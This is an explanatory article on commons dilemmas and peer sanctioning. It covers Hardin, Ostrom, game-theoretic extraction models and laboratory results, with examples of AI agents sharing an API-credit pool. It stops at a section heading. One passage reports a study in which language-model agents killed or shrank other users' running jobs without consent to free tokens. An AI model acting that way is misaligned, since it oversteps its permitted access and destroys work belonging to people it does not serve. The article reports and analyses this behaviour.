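# Commons dilemmas with and without peer sanctioning: what resource-extraction experiments show about people and AI agents

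## What a commons dilemma is and what counts as peer sanctioning

A commons dilemma is a situation in which several users share a limited resource and each gains by taking more than the resource can sustain. In one recent case, a company gives a team of language-model agents (programs in which a large language model repeatedly observes a situation and chooses actions) a shared pool of API credits, which pay for calls to an outside service, and refills the pool once a day. An agent that makes an extra call gets the whole benefit for its own task but leaves fewer credits for the entire team. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, use this case to show how a team can exhaust the credits well before the refill, stalling every task, including those of agents that used the service modestly.

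Fishers on the Georges Bank, about 150 miles off the New England coast, faced much the same incentives. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom began *Governing the Commons* (1990) with their case. By 1989, catches of cod, flounder and haddock had fallen to a quarter of their 1960s level. Everyone knew that overfishing was the basic problem, but they could not agree on how to solve it.

### Common-pool resources and other goods

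Both the credits and the fish are common-pool resources. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) defines a common-pool resource as one where it is difficult to keep users out or limit them, and where whatever one user takes is no longer there for the others. Economists call the first property non-excludability and the second subtractability (or rivalry). Goods can be sorted into four types by whether they have each property.

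| | What one user takes leaves less for others | One user's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep users out | Common-pool resource: fishing grounds, groundwater, forests | Public good: national defense, weather forecasts |
| Easy to keep users out | Private good: food, clothing | Club good: cinemas, private parks |

The contrast with public goods games matters most here because much of what researchers know about punishment comes from them. In those experiments, players contribute to a shared benefit and are tempted to give too little, whereas in a commons they are tempted to take too much. Taking from a commons is called extraction, though many authors say appropriation or harvesting.

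"Hard to keep users out" is a matter of degree. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) calls exclusion "nontrivial (but not necessarily impossible)". The definition also leaves open who owns the resource, which can belong to a state, a village, a firm or nobody. The incentive to overuse it depends heavily on any rules the owner sets.

This makes the API pool a slightly unusual commons, because a company can quickly give each agent its own allowance, whereas the open sea is hard to fence off. *Global Coherence* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, concludes that quotas are enough to protect a budget that just adds up the calls each agent makes. Quotas turn the common pool into a set of private ones, though, so an agent with little to do holds credits that a busy one could use. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), which relays a story about one student accidentally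 using up a whole course's token budget, calls usage limits a quick but naive fix. An API pool therefore stays a commons largely because someone prefers the flexibility of sharing.

### A budget, a stock and a flow

Common-pool resources differ in what overuse does to them, and the differences affect how much good a punishment can do after the fact.

The pool of credits gets the same refill each day however much the agents left, so heavy use today does not reduce tomorrow's refill. Within a day, though, a credit used on a trivial call is unavailable for an important one. The group loses out because some calls are worth more than others; if all were worth the same, it would not matter who made them. A peer who punishes an agent after the pool is empty cannot recover that day's lost work and can only encourage restraint on later days.

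In a fishery, the stock is the amount of fish that exists now, and regrowth is the amount added naturally each period. Regrowth is usually largest when the stock is mid-sized, because a nearly empty fishing ground has few fish left to breed and a full one has little room for more. The maximum sustainable yield is the largest amount that users can take every period without shrinking the stock. Overuse is more dangerous here than with a fixed budget because taking too much this year also reduces next year's regrowth. A penalty that arrives after the stock has collapsed may change behavior without bringing back the fish.

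The capacity of a transmission line, or of a service that accepts a limited number of requests per minute, is a flow that becomes congested. Capacity left unused in one minute can't be saved for the next. Heavy use slows or blocks everyone, but the damage mostly ends when use falls. If heavy users cut back because of a sanction, the benefit is almost immediate.

Many real systems combine these. An AI service may cap both calls per minute and spending per day, so its users share a flow and a budget.

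### Nash equilibrium, group optimum and share of the maximum

An invented example shows how self-interest can conflict with the group's interest. Ten agents share 1,000 credits a day and take their turns in random order. Finishing a job uses 100 credits and is worth $10 to the agent's user. Polishing the finished job uses another 100 credits and adds $1. Unspent credits expire at midnight.

If every agent stops once its job is finished, the pool covers all ten jobs and the users together get $100. This is the group optimum, the pattern of extraction that gives the users the largest total payoff. But an agent whose turn comes while plenty of credits remain can earn its own user an extra dollar by polishing, whatever the other nine do. If all ten agents try to do this, the first five empty the pool, the other five get nothing, and the total is only $55.

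That second outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user can gain by changing only their own choice. If only one agent gives up polishing, it loses a dollar if its turn comes early and gains nothing if its turn comes late. The incentive stays the same even if everyone understands that the average user gets $5.50 when $10 was possible. The equilibrium is a prediction about users who care only about their own payoff and correctly anticipate one another. Whether people or programs behave that way has to be tested empirically.

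The share of the maximum is the group's surplus from the resource as a percentage of the surplus at the group optimum, here 55 percent. It puts different resources on one scale. The definition of surplus has to account for what else users could do with their time. In the standard setup that Ostrom describes, each user divides the day between harvesting and a factory job at a fixed wage. The surplus in this setup is what the group earns from the resource beyond what the same hours would have earned in the factory. If a group crowds the resource so much that its hours there earn less than the wage, its share of the maximum is negative.

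### Fees and fines between users

In peer sanctioning, or peer punishment, the users of a resource punish one another directly, usually by paying a fee to impose a larger fine. Experimenters describe the strength of the punishment by the ratio of fine to fee. If an agent in the example pays $1 to take $3 from an agent that polished, the ratio is three. An agent that is certain to be fined $3 for polishing would lose much more than the $1 it gains.

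At a ratio of one, punisher and target lose the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. At a ratio of three, the target loses three dollars for each dollar the punisher spends, so the punisher gains two dollars relative to the target. A high ratio therefore makes it cheaper to discipline others, but also cheaper to punish a rival just to finish ahead.

Three complications come up repeatedly in the research:

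- Second-order free riding means enjoying the restraint that punishment produces while leaving others to pay for the punishing.
- Counter-punishment means punishing someone in return for having been punished.
- Antisocial punishment means punishing people who cooperated at least as much as the punisher did. In a commons, these are users who took no more than the punisher took.

The punishments among these all use the same fee and fine, so a researcher who wants to tell discipline from revenge needs to record who had taken what and who had punished whom before, as well as the number of sanctions.

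Several other responses to overuse resemble peer sanctioning but work differently. Verbal reproach may shame a heavy user, but it takes away no earnings, even in experiments where the speaker has to pay to send the message. Exclusion bars a user from the resource altogether, which can be far harsher than a fine, but users of a common-pool resource often lack the power to shut people out. When an authority imposes the fine, users do not have to decide whom to punish or pay a fee each time, which largely removes the temptation to leave the punishing to others. However, the authority must be informed and willing to act. Some arrangements combine features of peer sanctioning and punishment by an authority. Fishers who vote for a schedule of fines and then impose those fines on one another are still practicing peer sanctioning, but hiring a guard to impose them brings the arrangement closer to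 punishment by an authority.

Interference with a rival for one's own gain is the easiest of these to confuse with punishment, especially among AI agents. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents working for researchers shared an overnight token budget smaller than total demand and had a tool that could kill or shrink running jobs. Agents built on some models used it on other users' jobs without consent. The target loses something, as it would under a fine, but killing a job can free tokens for the agent that kills it, whereas a punisher pays a fee and gets nothing back directly. Punishment also responds to what the target did. An agent that would kill the same job whether its owner had been greedy or frugal is competing for tokens rather than punishing. An agent can also do both, for example by stopping only the heaviest user's job and then spending the freed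 tokens itself. It is often impossible to tell from the action log alone which motive an agent had.

### Why gross and net payoffs both matter

Punishment uses up some of the wealth it is supposed to protect. The gross payoff is what the group earns before anyone subtracts the costs of fees and fines, and the net payoff is what remains afterward. In the usual experimental design the fine goes to nobody, so the group loses the fee and the fine together. (If the fine went to another user, it would only move money around inside the group.)

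Suppose the ten agents can now punish one another, and some stop polishing as a result. Three agents still polish, four stop at the finished job, and the pool covers seven jobs instead of five. The gross payoff rises from $55 to $73. If two peers sanction each polisher, and each sanction costs the punisher $1 and the polisher $3, the six sanctions cost the group $24. The net payoff is then $49, less than the $55 the agents earned without punishment. With one sanction per polisher, the cost falls to $12 and the net payoff is $61. The sanctions reduce extraction equally in both cases, but the group is better off than it was without punishment only when each polisher is sanctioned once.

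A study that reports only gross payoffs can therefore make a group look successful even when its members punished each other to ruin. Reporting only net payoffs can hide a real change in extraction. This would be a serious omission for a stock that regrows, because the gains from many later seasons of restraint might make up for the losses from heavy punishment early on. The timing of sanctions matters for the same reason. A credible threat costs nothing if nobody has to carry it out, so few sanctions in the late rounds may mean that punishment has worked, or that everyone has given up on it.

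### Hardin's claim and Ostrom's reply

The modern debate goes back to *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin argued that appeals to conscience would not help because people who ignored them would keep the advantage. He thought private property did something to deter people from exhausting resources but did not prevent pollution, and he otherwise relied on "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Many policy analysts concluded from the essay that users cannot solve the problem themselves and that an outside authority must impose the rules.

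Ostrom answered that neither the state nor the market has been uniformly successful at keeping natural resources productive, and that some communities have governed theirs for long periods through institutions resembling neither. Eight years later, she stated more sharply that overuse is not inescapable when many users face a commons dilemma. Admirers sometimes overstate this claim. She acknowledged that some commons dilemmas had continued unabated, and asked which features of a resource and its users make self-government likely. She objected mainly to the portrayal of users as people without norms who maximize immediate gains and cannot change the rules they live under.

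Hardin wanted the people affected by coercion to agree to it, and the self-governing groups that Ostrom studied commonly punish rule-breakers. The two disagree less about coercion itself than about whether resource users can supply it themselves. Ostrom and colleagues made that disagreement testable by separating the "covenant", an agreement that users reach by talking, from the "sword", the power to sanction one another, and studying each alone and then both together.

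The same disagreement now arises over AI agents. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint will fail between organizations, because a firm whose agents hold back soon loses out to firms whose agents do not. They accept that monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions (penalties that start small and grow with repeated violations) can sustain a commons. But none of the remedies they list for the shared pool lets one agent fine another. Each is part of either the agreement between the organizations or the infrastructure the agents run on.

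## What game theory predicts about extraction and punishment

Game theory predicts that selfish users who know when their dealings end will overuse the resource, and that none of them will pay to punish the others for it. The prediction changes considerably if the users expect to keep meeting, or if some of them care how their earnings compare with other people's. Most of the arithmetic below uses the game that Ostrom and colleagues studied in the laboratory, which is small enough to solve by hand.

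### The eight-user game

Eight players each receive tokens at the start of a round, 10 in some experiments and 25 in others. They can put each token into an outside activity, which pays 5 cents per token whatever the others do, or into the shared resource. Putting tokens into the resource represents extracting from it. If the group puts in X tokens, it earns 23X − 0.25X² cents, split in proportion to the tokens each player put in. In *Appropriating the Commons*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002) solve this game for selfish players and again for players with a sense of fairness.

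Each token in the resource earns the group's return divided by X, or 23 − 0.25X cents, so each added token lowers the return on every token by a quarter of a cent. The outside activity pays 5 cents per token, so the group's surplus from investing in the resource instead is 18X − 0.25X² cents.

To find the group optimum, consider what a little more extraction does to this surplus. It adds 18 − 0.5X cents per token, which reaches zero at X = 36. The surplus there is 324 cents, or 40.5 cents per player if everyone puts in 4.5 tokens. (With whole tokens, four players can put in 4 and four can put in 5.)

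A selfish player maximizes only their own surplus. If the other seven players put in Y tokens in total, a player who puts in x tokens gets a surplus of x(18 − 0.25(Y + x)), which is largest when x = (72 − Y)/2. If the others put in 8 tokens each, Y is 56 and the best reply is also 8, so nobody gains by changing. This is the only Nash equilibrium for selfish players. The group puts in 64 tokens and gets a surplus of 128 cents (16 per player), which is 39.5 percent of the maximum. Groups of people often put in close to 64 tokens in total, although individuals rarely choose exactly 8.

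| Tokens in the resource | Return per token (cents) | Group surplus (cents) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36: group optimum | 14 | 324 | 100% |
| 64: Nash equilibrium | 7 | 128 | 39.5% |
| 72: return equals the outside wage | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 80: everyone puts in 10 tokens | 3 | −160 | −49% |

Now suppose that seven players keep to 4.5 tokens each and the eighth maximizes only its own surplus. Its best reply is 20.25 tokens, or 20 if tokens must be whole. With 20 tokens, its surplus rises from 40.5 to 102.5 cents, a gain of 62. The other seven each lose a little over 17 cents, about 122 cents in total, so the group is 60 cents worse off.

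A deviation this large is possible only with the 25-token endowment. A player with 10 tokens can put in at most 10, which earns that player about 36 cents more and costs each of the others about 6 cents. The Nash equilibrium is the same for both endowments, but a single greedy player can do far more damage with the larger one.

The temptation to take more also depends on how much the others take. If the other seven already put in 8 tokens each, a player who moves from 4.5 tokens to 8 gains only 3 cents. If the others were holding back, the same player could gain 62 cents. A fine that would restrain someone in an overused commons may therefore be much too small to protect a well-managed one.

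More users make the equilibrium worse. With n selfish players and the same resource, each puts in 72/(n + 1) tokens, and together they get 4n/(n + 1)² of the maximum. A single user gets 100 percent, two users get 89 percent, and twenty get 18 percent. As the number of users grows, each bears a smaller share of the harm from an extra token and so has less reason to hold back.

### When the stock regrows

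Every round of the eight-user game starts afresh, which fits a congested service better than a fishery. For a living stock, biologists often use the logistic rule:

regrowth = r × S × (1 − S/K)

S is the current stock, K is the largest stock the environment can support, and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. Regrowth peaks at S = K/2, so the maximum sustainable yield is rK/4.

In a hypothetical fishery with K = 1,000 tonnes and r = 0.4, a stock of 500 tonnes regrows by 100 tonnes a year, which fishers can take indefinitely. If they take 120 instead, the stock shrinks by 20 tonnes in the first year and by 73 in the thirteenth, and in the fourteenth fewer than 120 tonnes remain. The decline speeds up because regrowth shrinks along with the stock. Even a smaller catch can be risky when the stock is low. The fishery can supply 64 tonnes a year from a stock of 800 or from a stock of 200,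 but at 200 a single bad year can start a collapse, because regrowth then drops below the catch.

Even a sole owner would not usually aim for the maximum sustainable yield. An extra tonne left in the water raises the next year's regrowth by r(1 − 2S/K) tonnes, which is zero at a stock of 500 tonnes. An owner who has no fishing costs and can earn 10 percent a year elsewhere earns the most by reducing the stock to 375 tonnes, where the last tonne left in the water also earns 10 percent. If the owner could earn more than 40 percent elsewhere, catching everything would be most profitable. So a depleted stock does not by itself show that users failed to cooperate, because they may have been impatient.

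Separating the effects of impatience and rivalry requires a model that includes both. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) supplied the standard one, in which two countries fish the same stock. Each year's stock equals the amount left in the water the year before, raised to a power α between 0 and 1. In the model's units, the stock settles at 1 if nobody fishes. A country's satisfaction is the logarithm of its catch, so an extra tonne matters more when the catch is small. Each country multiplies next year's satisfaction by a discount factor δ, a number below 1 that is higher for more patient countries.

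In the model that Amir and Nannerup (2000) solve in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, two cooperating countries together take a fraction 1 − αδ of the stock each year. If each country instead chooses its best fraction given what the other takes, each takes (1 − αδ)/(2 − αδ) of the stock.

With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, cooperating countries take 55 percent of the stock each year, while rivals take 35.5 percent each, or 71 percent together. The stock settles at 0.45 under cooperation and 0.29 under rivalry. At those levels, the rivals catch 17 percent less fish each year despite taking a larger share of the stock. Impatience is the same in both cases, so rivalry accounts for the whole difference.

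This happens because a country gets only part of the reward for its own restraint. It knows that the rival will catch 35.5 percent of any extra fish in next year's stock, so leaving fish in the water is worth only 64.5 percent of what it would be if the rival's catch stayed the same. With more rivals, each country keeps even less of the reward. When the calculation is extended to eight countries, they take 91 percent of the stock each year, and their steady catch is about a third of what it would be if they cooperated.

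The stock in this model never disappears, but that is a product of the growth rule, under which a tiny remnant multiplies very fast. Amir and Nannerup also work through a rule under which the stock left in the water grows by the same percentage each year, whatever its size. At δ = 0.9, the outcome depends on that percentage:

- Below about 11 percent, the stock dwindles toward zero even if the countries cooperate.
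- Between about 11 and 22 percent, it grows under cooperation and dwindles toward zero under rivalry.
- Above about 22 percent, it grows in both cases, though more slowly under rivalry.

Whether the resource survives depends on cooperation only in the middle band. In a different model, from *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, selfish users similarly preserve the resource indefinitely if it regrows fast enough and deplete it if it regrows more slowly. An experimenter who chooses a fast-growing stock may therefore see it survive without learning much about the users' restraint.

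### Why depletion is not inevitable

In the fish war equilibrium, each country takes a fixed fraction of whatever stock it finds. Other equilibria exist even if the countries base their catches only on the current stock, and not on who caught what in the past. Dutta and Sundaram (1993) show in *The Tragedy of the Commons?* that these equilibria need not lead to overexploitation, and give an example in which the users take too little.

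A rule based only on the stock can still contain a threat. If both countries fish lightly while the stock is above some level and heavily once it falls below, neither wants to push it below that level. If the level is high, the countries may leave more fish in the water than is good for them. Dutta and Sundaram also prove that memoryless equilibria always leave the users with less than the best achievable payoffs, even when they avoid depletion.

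In a related model, *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* shows that a sufficiently productive resource has infinitely many memoryless equilibria. All of them involve overexploitation, but some keep the stock near its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. With enough users, fishing as hard as possible is also an equilibrium. The theory therefore does not predict a unique outcome, and the fixed-fraction solution is popular partly because it is easy to compute.

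Users who remember what others did can make more direct threats. The folk theorem applies when the same players repeat a game with no known last round. If they give the future enough weight, nearly any division of payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

In the eight-user game with 25 tokens, suppose that everyone puts in 4.5 tokens until someone puts in more, after which everyone puts in 8 in every later round. A player who puts in 20 tokens gains 62 cents in that round but loses 24.5 cents (40.5 minus 16) in each later one. This is unprofitable if the discount factor is at least 0.72. If players value later money as much as present money, that means at least a 72 percent chance after each round that another will follow, or an average game length of at least three and a half rounds.

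That condition is easy to meet, but the threat is crude. Carrying it out punishes the seven players who did nothing wrong along with the one who did. Even a single mistake would cost the group 196 cents in every later round.

The same logic applies to a fishery. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987), the countries in the fish war can threaten to return to the extraction rates they would choose as rivals if either breaks an agreement. With α = 0.5, this threat can sustain the full cooperative catch whenever the discount factor exceeds about 0.55. Cave also concludes that repeated or severe defections limit what such threats can achieve.

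Amir and Nannerup find that if both countries commit at the start to their entire schedule of future catches, they reach the cooperative outcome without threats, even though each acts selfishly. A rival with a fixed schedule does not catch more when the stock is larger, so a country that leaves fish in the water keeps all of the benefit. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could ask fishers to submit binding plans instead of negotiating quotas.

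The proof assumes that stock growth is perfectly predictable and that each country always leaves enough fish for the other's scheduled catch. The second condition is much of what enforcement has to achieve in practice. Still, the result shows that more information does not always help, since countries that see the current stock and react to it do worse in this model than countries that cannot see it.

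### How large a fine has to be

Peer sanctioning lets players penalize only the person who over-extracts. In the 25-token game, a player who takes 20 tokens while the others hold to 4.5 gains 62 cents, so fines on that player must total at least that much to cancel the gain. Ostrom reports that laboratory fines ranged from 10 to 80 cents. If fines and token earnings are on the same scale, this would take seven punishers at 10 cents each but only one at 80 cents.

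| Fine from each punisher (cents) | Punishers needed | Chance with which each of the seven must punish |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 89% |
| 20 | 4 | 44% |
| 40 | 2 | 22% |
| 80 | 1 | 11% |

The last column shows how likely each of the other seven players must be to punish, if they decide independently, for the expected fine to reach 62 cents. That is just enough to deter a player who cares only about average earnings. Fines of 10 cents are enough only if nearly everyone punishes nearly every time, but 80-cent fines are enough even if players seldom punish.

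Fines that total less than the gain from overuse may not deter a selfish player. If two people each fine a heavy user 20 cents, the heavy user still comes out 22 cents ahead, so they pay the fines and keep taking as much. The fines would deter smaller excesses, however. A player who takes one token more than 4.5 gains less than 8 cents, so one 10-cent fine is enough. This favors fines that rise with the amount taken. A charge of about 7.9 cents for each token above 4.5 would make 4.5 the best choice for every player, because at the group optimum a small increase in extraction costs the others 7.9 cents per token.

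Carrying out the punishment costs the group more than the offense did, though. Four 20-cent fines, each with a 5-cent fee, cost 100 cents in total, while the offense cost 60. If the fines have no effect on later behavior, the group would have been better off ignoring the offense. If they stop the player from doing it again, the savings exceed the cost of the fines after two more rounds.

### Why selfish players leave the punishing to others

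Backward induction, which means solving a game from its last round to its first, implies that selfish players will never impose these fines. In the last round, players decide about fines after everyone has extracted, so a fine can't raise the punisher's earnings and nobody pays the fee. Everyone foresees this and puts in 8 tokens. In the round before, a fine can't change what players will do in the last round, so nobody pays then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so a group of selfish players puts in 64 tokens each round, as it would without fines.

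Adding more rounds does not make cooperation an equilibrium as long as the players know which round is the last. *The role of decentralized punishment*, from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The argument also requires that all the players are selfish, and that each is confident the others are selfish and reason in this way.

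Even without those assumptions, the problem of who pays remains. Suppose an 80-cent fine, which costs the punisher 20 cents, would make a heavy user hold back for the remaining ten rounds. Each of the other seven would gain about 174 cents from this. Any of them should be willing to pay the 20 cents if nobody else will, but each would rather someone else did, which is the temptation to second-order free riding.

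If the seven decide at the same moment and can't talk, there is an equilibrium in which each punishes with probability of about 30 percent. Nobody punishes in 8 percent of cases, and on average two people pay to punish when one would be enough. The players therefore risk both too little punishment and too much, and a way to decide whose turn it is would help with both.

Punishing people who fail to punish also requires a sacrifice, so it leaves the same question of why anyone would do it. *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation* compares punishing to contributing to a public good, since everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. It lists several proposed solutions, including reputation, competition between groups, excluding free riders, and letting people opt out of the group activity.

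### Repeated play and a sense of fairness

Repeated play can make punishing worthwhile even for selfish people, as long as nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose the eight players agree on who will fine whom, each fine takes 80 cents from its target and costs the punisher 20 cents, and everyone goes back to 8 tokens for good if the appointed punisher fails to act. A heavy user then loses more in fines than it gains from overuse in the same round. The appointed punisher can pay 20 cents now or give up 24.5 cents in every later round, and prefers to pay if the discount factor is at least 0.45. The threat without fines required at least 0.72, so targeted fines can support cooperation in groups that expect to meet for a much shorter time.

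The theory doesn't predict that players will choose this solution, because putting in 8 tokens each and never punishing is still an equilibrium. The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't explain how a group of strangers would settle on the right threats, especially if they can't talk.

Falk and colleagues instead assume that players can care about inequality as well as their own earnings. In their model of inequity aversion, a player's satisfaction equals its own earnings minus two penalties. The first is a weight A times the average amount by which others are ahead of the player, and the second is a weight B times the average amount by which others are behind. People generally mind being behind more than being ahead, so A is at least as large as B. For a selfish player, both weights are zero.

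Without fines, fair-minded players make little difference. A player who would hold back if the seven others did doesn't want to be exploited, and the only way to get even with a heavy user is to extract more. A single selfish player rules out any equilibrium in which all eight take the same amount below 8. Equilibria with unequal amounts require at least five players who strongly dislike being ahead. If a quarter of people are selfish, only about 10% of random eight-player groups contain no selfish player, so Falk and colleagues expect most groups to overuse the resource.

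Fines let the fair-minded players hurt the heavy user without hurting one another. In a two-person comparison, someone with A = 4 who is behind will give up $1 if doing so takes at least $1.25 from the person ahead. Punishing alone is harder to justify in a larger group, because the punisher narrows the gap with the heavy user but falls behind everyone who didn't pay to punish.

With the weights Falk and colleagues use in an illustration, A = 4 and B = 0.6, their condition implies that a lone enforcer among eight players will punish only if the fine is at least 8.75 times the fee. The required ratio falls to about 5.3 with four enforcers and 1.85 with seven, because someone who sees others paying feels less disadvantaged by paying too and would feel bad about letting them bear the cost. If the ratio is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which even the selfish players hold back and nobody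 has to impose a fine.

Falk and colleagues applied this model after seeing the experimental results, and they set aside a competing fairness model partly because it wrongly predicts who gets punished. The good fit is therefore weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. The model also implies that nobody will punish when the fine is no larger than the fee, since punishing then can't narrow any gap in earnings. Yet in a public goods game where the two were equal, Falk and colleagues found that 46.8 percent of cooperators punished defectors. Some people evidently want to hurt those who behaved badly, even when doing so doesn't even out earnings.

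Communication can also help players cooperate if they care about fairness. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player commons. If both players extract little, each gets 10, and if both extract a lot, each gets 5. A player who extracts a lot while the other extracts little gets 15, so a selfish player always does better by extracting a lot. A fair-minded player dislikes cheating someone who cooperates and values that 15 at only 9, so the best reply is to match what the other player does. Two fair-minded players therefore have two equilibria, one where both extract little and one where both extract a lot, and they mainly need to know which to expect. An unenforceable promise may be enough for that, but it should not change what purely selfish players do.

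### When punishing gets cheaper as more people join

In the eight-user game, every punisher pays the same fee however many others take part. Outside the laboratory, confronting someone alone may be dangerous, but confronting them in a group of ten carries little risk. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models how punishment evolves when the burden on each punisher falls as more people join in. The model concerns contributions to a shared benefit, but the problem of who bears the burden of punishing is the same in a commons.

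Groups of 18 form and interact for 25 periods on average. At the start, players willing to punish can signal this at a cost. Everyone then decides whether to cooperate. Punishers then punish defectors, but only if enough others signaled, so a lone punisher in a group of nonpunishers loses only the cost of the signal. If m people punish a defector, each pays k/m², where k is the cost of punishing alone. With four punishers, each pays k/16, for a total of k/4. Types that earn more than average become more common in the next generation.

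Punishment survives second-order free riding here because a group sometimes needs every punisher it has. Suppose it takes four punishers to act. In a group with exactly four, if any one of them stopped punishing, cooperation would collapse for everyone, including the one that stopped. In a group with more than four, an extra punisher bears the burden of punishing without changing the outcome, and in a group with fewer, punishers signal but don't act. As punishers spread, more groups have surplus punishers, and the advantage of punishing shrinks until punishers and nonpunishers do equally well. The population then stays mixed. A type that cooperates under threat but never punishes can replace the nonpunishers, but it can't drive out the punishers.

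Punishment is harder to establish than to maintain. If groups form at random, a population without punishers is also stable, because the first few punishers rarely end up in the same group. Boyd and colleagues therefore assume a relatedness of 0.07 within groups, which roughly matches estimates for human foragers. Punishers can then spread from very small numbers if no more than four are needed to act and cooperation produces four times what cooperators give up, but not if it produces only twice as much as they give up. Groups of 18 that need four punishers achieve about two-thirds of the gains that higher thresholds would allow.

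These results depend on the total cost of punishing a defector falling as more people join in. If it stays the same, punishers must already be much more common before selection favors them. The signal must also be costly enough to make bluffing unprofitable. Laboratory games with a fixed fee leave out the falling cost, and usually the signaling too, so the failure of punishment in such a game would not refute the model. For the same reason, the model is little help to users who can punish only by paying a fixed fee, alone and without signaling.

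A more serious objection is that nonpunishers in the model never retaliate. According to *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014), the spread of punishment depends on that restriction. The eight-user game doesn't have it, so a heavy user can pay the same fee to fine someone who took less.

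## Laboratory experiments with a fixed yield curve

At Indiana University, Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker paid students to play the eight-user game, first with no way to talk or punish and then with one or both. They published the main results in 1992 and a fuller account, *Rules, games, and common-pool resources*, in 1994. Players paid to fine one another, which selfish people would never be expected to do in a game with a known end, and extraction fell. But the fines cost the groups more than they gained from extracting less, unless the players could talk first.

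Each round of this game starts afresh, so the yield curve is fixed. The instructions presented the resource and the outside activity as two markets, without mentioning fish or timber. According to Ostrom (2005), players had tables showing the result of any combination of choices, and a session ran for 20 to 30 rounds.

The reward for cooperating was modest. Players with 10 tokens would each earn 91 cents a round at the group optimum and 66 cents at the Nash equilibrium. Players with 25 tokens had a stronger temptation to overuse the resource, and full cooperation would gain them only 13 cents a round each, raising their earnings from 70 to 83 cents. These amounts reflect the experimenters' decision to pay the 25-token players only half of what they earned on the computer.

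Ostrom summarized the results at least twice, in her 1998 paper on commons tragedies and in a handbook chapter, *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom 2002), and the figures do not always match. The table gives the group's share of the maximum in the 25-token games, with the chapter's figures in the later columns.

| Treatment | 1998, gross | 2002, gross | 2002, net of fees and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
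| No talk, no fines | −3% | 21% | 21% |
| One talk | not given | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 73% | 73% |
| Fines only | 39% | 37% | 9% |
| One talk, then fines set by the experimenters | 85% | 85% | 67% |
| Group talks and adopts its own fines | 93% | 93% | 90% |

### Overuse without talk or fines

Groups with 10 tokens per player earned 37 percent of the maximum, close to the 39.5 percent that theory predicts. Groups with 25 tokens per player earned −3 percent, slightly less than if they had not used the resource at all.

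Individual players followed the theory much less closely than these averages did. Ostrom describes a pulsing pattern in which players put in more and more until the return dropped sharply, then cut back until it recovered, then started again. Some players said afterward that they put in more whenever the last round's return had been above 5 cents and less whenever it had been below.

That rule of thumb probably explains much of the poor result with 25 tokens. The surplus is zero at 72 tokens, where the return is 5 cents, so players who follow the rule will keep returning to that total. Players with 10 tokens each can't overshoot it by much because they have only 80 between them. Players with 25 each have 200, and would lose 27 cents on each token if they put in all of them. Peter Deadman later programmed simulated players with similar rules of thumb and reproduced both the pulsing and the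 gap between the two versions, so neither requires players to work out an equilibrium.

The −3 percent figure also doesn't show how much the groups learned. In *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource*, Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2014) averaged the Indiana data over blocks of five rounds. The 25-token groups earned −22 percent in the first block, −3 percent in the second, 17 percent in the third and 34 percent in the fourth. The 10-token groups fell from 52 percent to 36 percent. There were only three sessions of each kind.

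Players in the other treatments could talk or fine each other only after ten rounds, by which time groups that could do neither were already improving. These treatments should therefore be compared with the later baseline rounds, which is probably why the 2002 chapter puts the 25-token baseline at 21 percent. In the recalculated data, the last ten baseline rounds average about 25 percent.

### Talk without fines

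In the sessions with repeated talk, players left their terminals before each round, sat in a circle and discussed what to do, then went back and chose in private. Nobody enforced their agreements. Players learned only the group's total afterward, so they could tell when someone had broken an agreement but not who.

When players had 10 tokens and could talk, groups earned close to 100 percent of the maximum, and players exceeded the agreed amount in only 19 of 368 decisions. With 25 tokens, they exceeded the agreed amount 13 percent of the time, and 25 percent of the time if they had been able to talk only once. Groups whose members had to pay before they could talk still earned about 80 percent of the maximum, compared with 34 percent without talk.

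The groups did some arithmetic in these conversations, but that was not the main benefit. Ostrom reports that when Moir (1995) told players which joint strategy would earn the group the most, extraction changed only in the next round. Players who talked could also make promises to one another and complain when someone broke them. One typical complaint was that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Nobody knew who the offender was, so the scolding could not single out the wrong person. Offenders tended to return to the promised level after such remarks.

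The difference between 62 and 73 percent for repeated talk seems to come from the choice of sessions and rounds. Buckley and colleagues note that the 1992 paper covers three sessions and the 1994 book six. They calculate that the six sessions average 70 percent over all fifteen rounds with talk but 62 percent over the last five, so the lower figure may cover only those last rounds. Results in the last five rounds also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across sessions, so some groups kept their agreements going while others lost nearly all their gains.

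Communication helped even less in a larger game that several of the same researchers had run in Canada. Twelve players with 28 tokens each typed messages in a chat window before every round. They earned 65 percent of the maximum in the first five rounds and 39 percent in the last five, not far above the 28 percent predicted for selfish players. The reason is unclear because the game had more players, typed messages instead of conversation, and a finer range of choices than the 10-token game. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the range of choices matters. When players choose among 29 amounts, exceeding the agreed level by one token hardly changes anyone's earnings, but with 11 amounts it makes a visible difference.

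### Fines without talk

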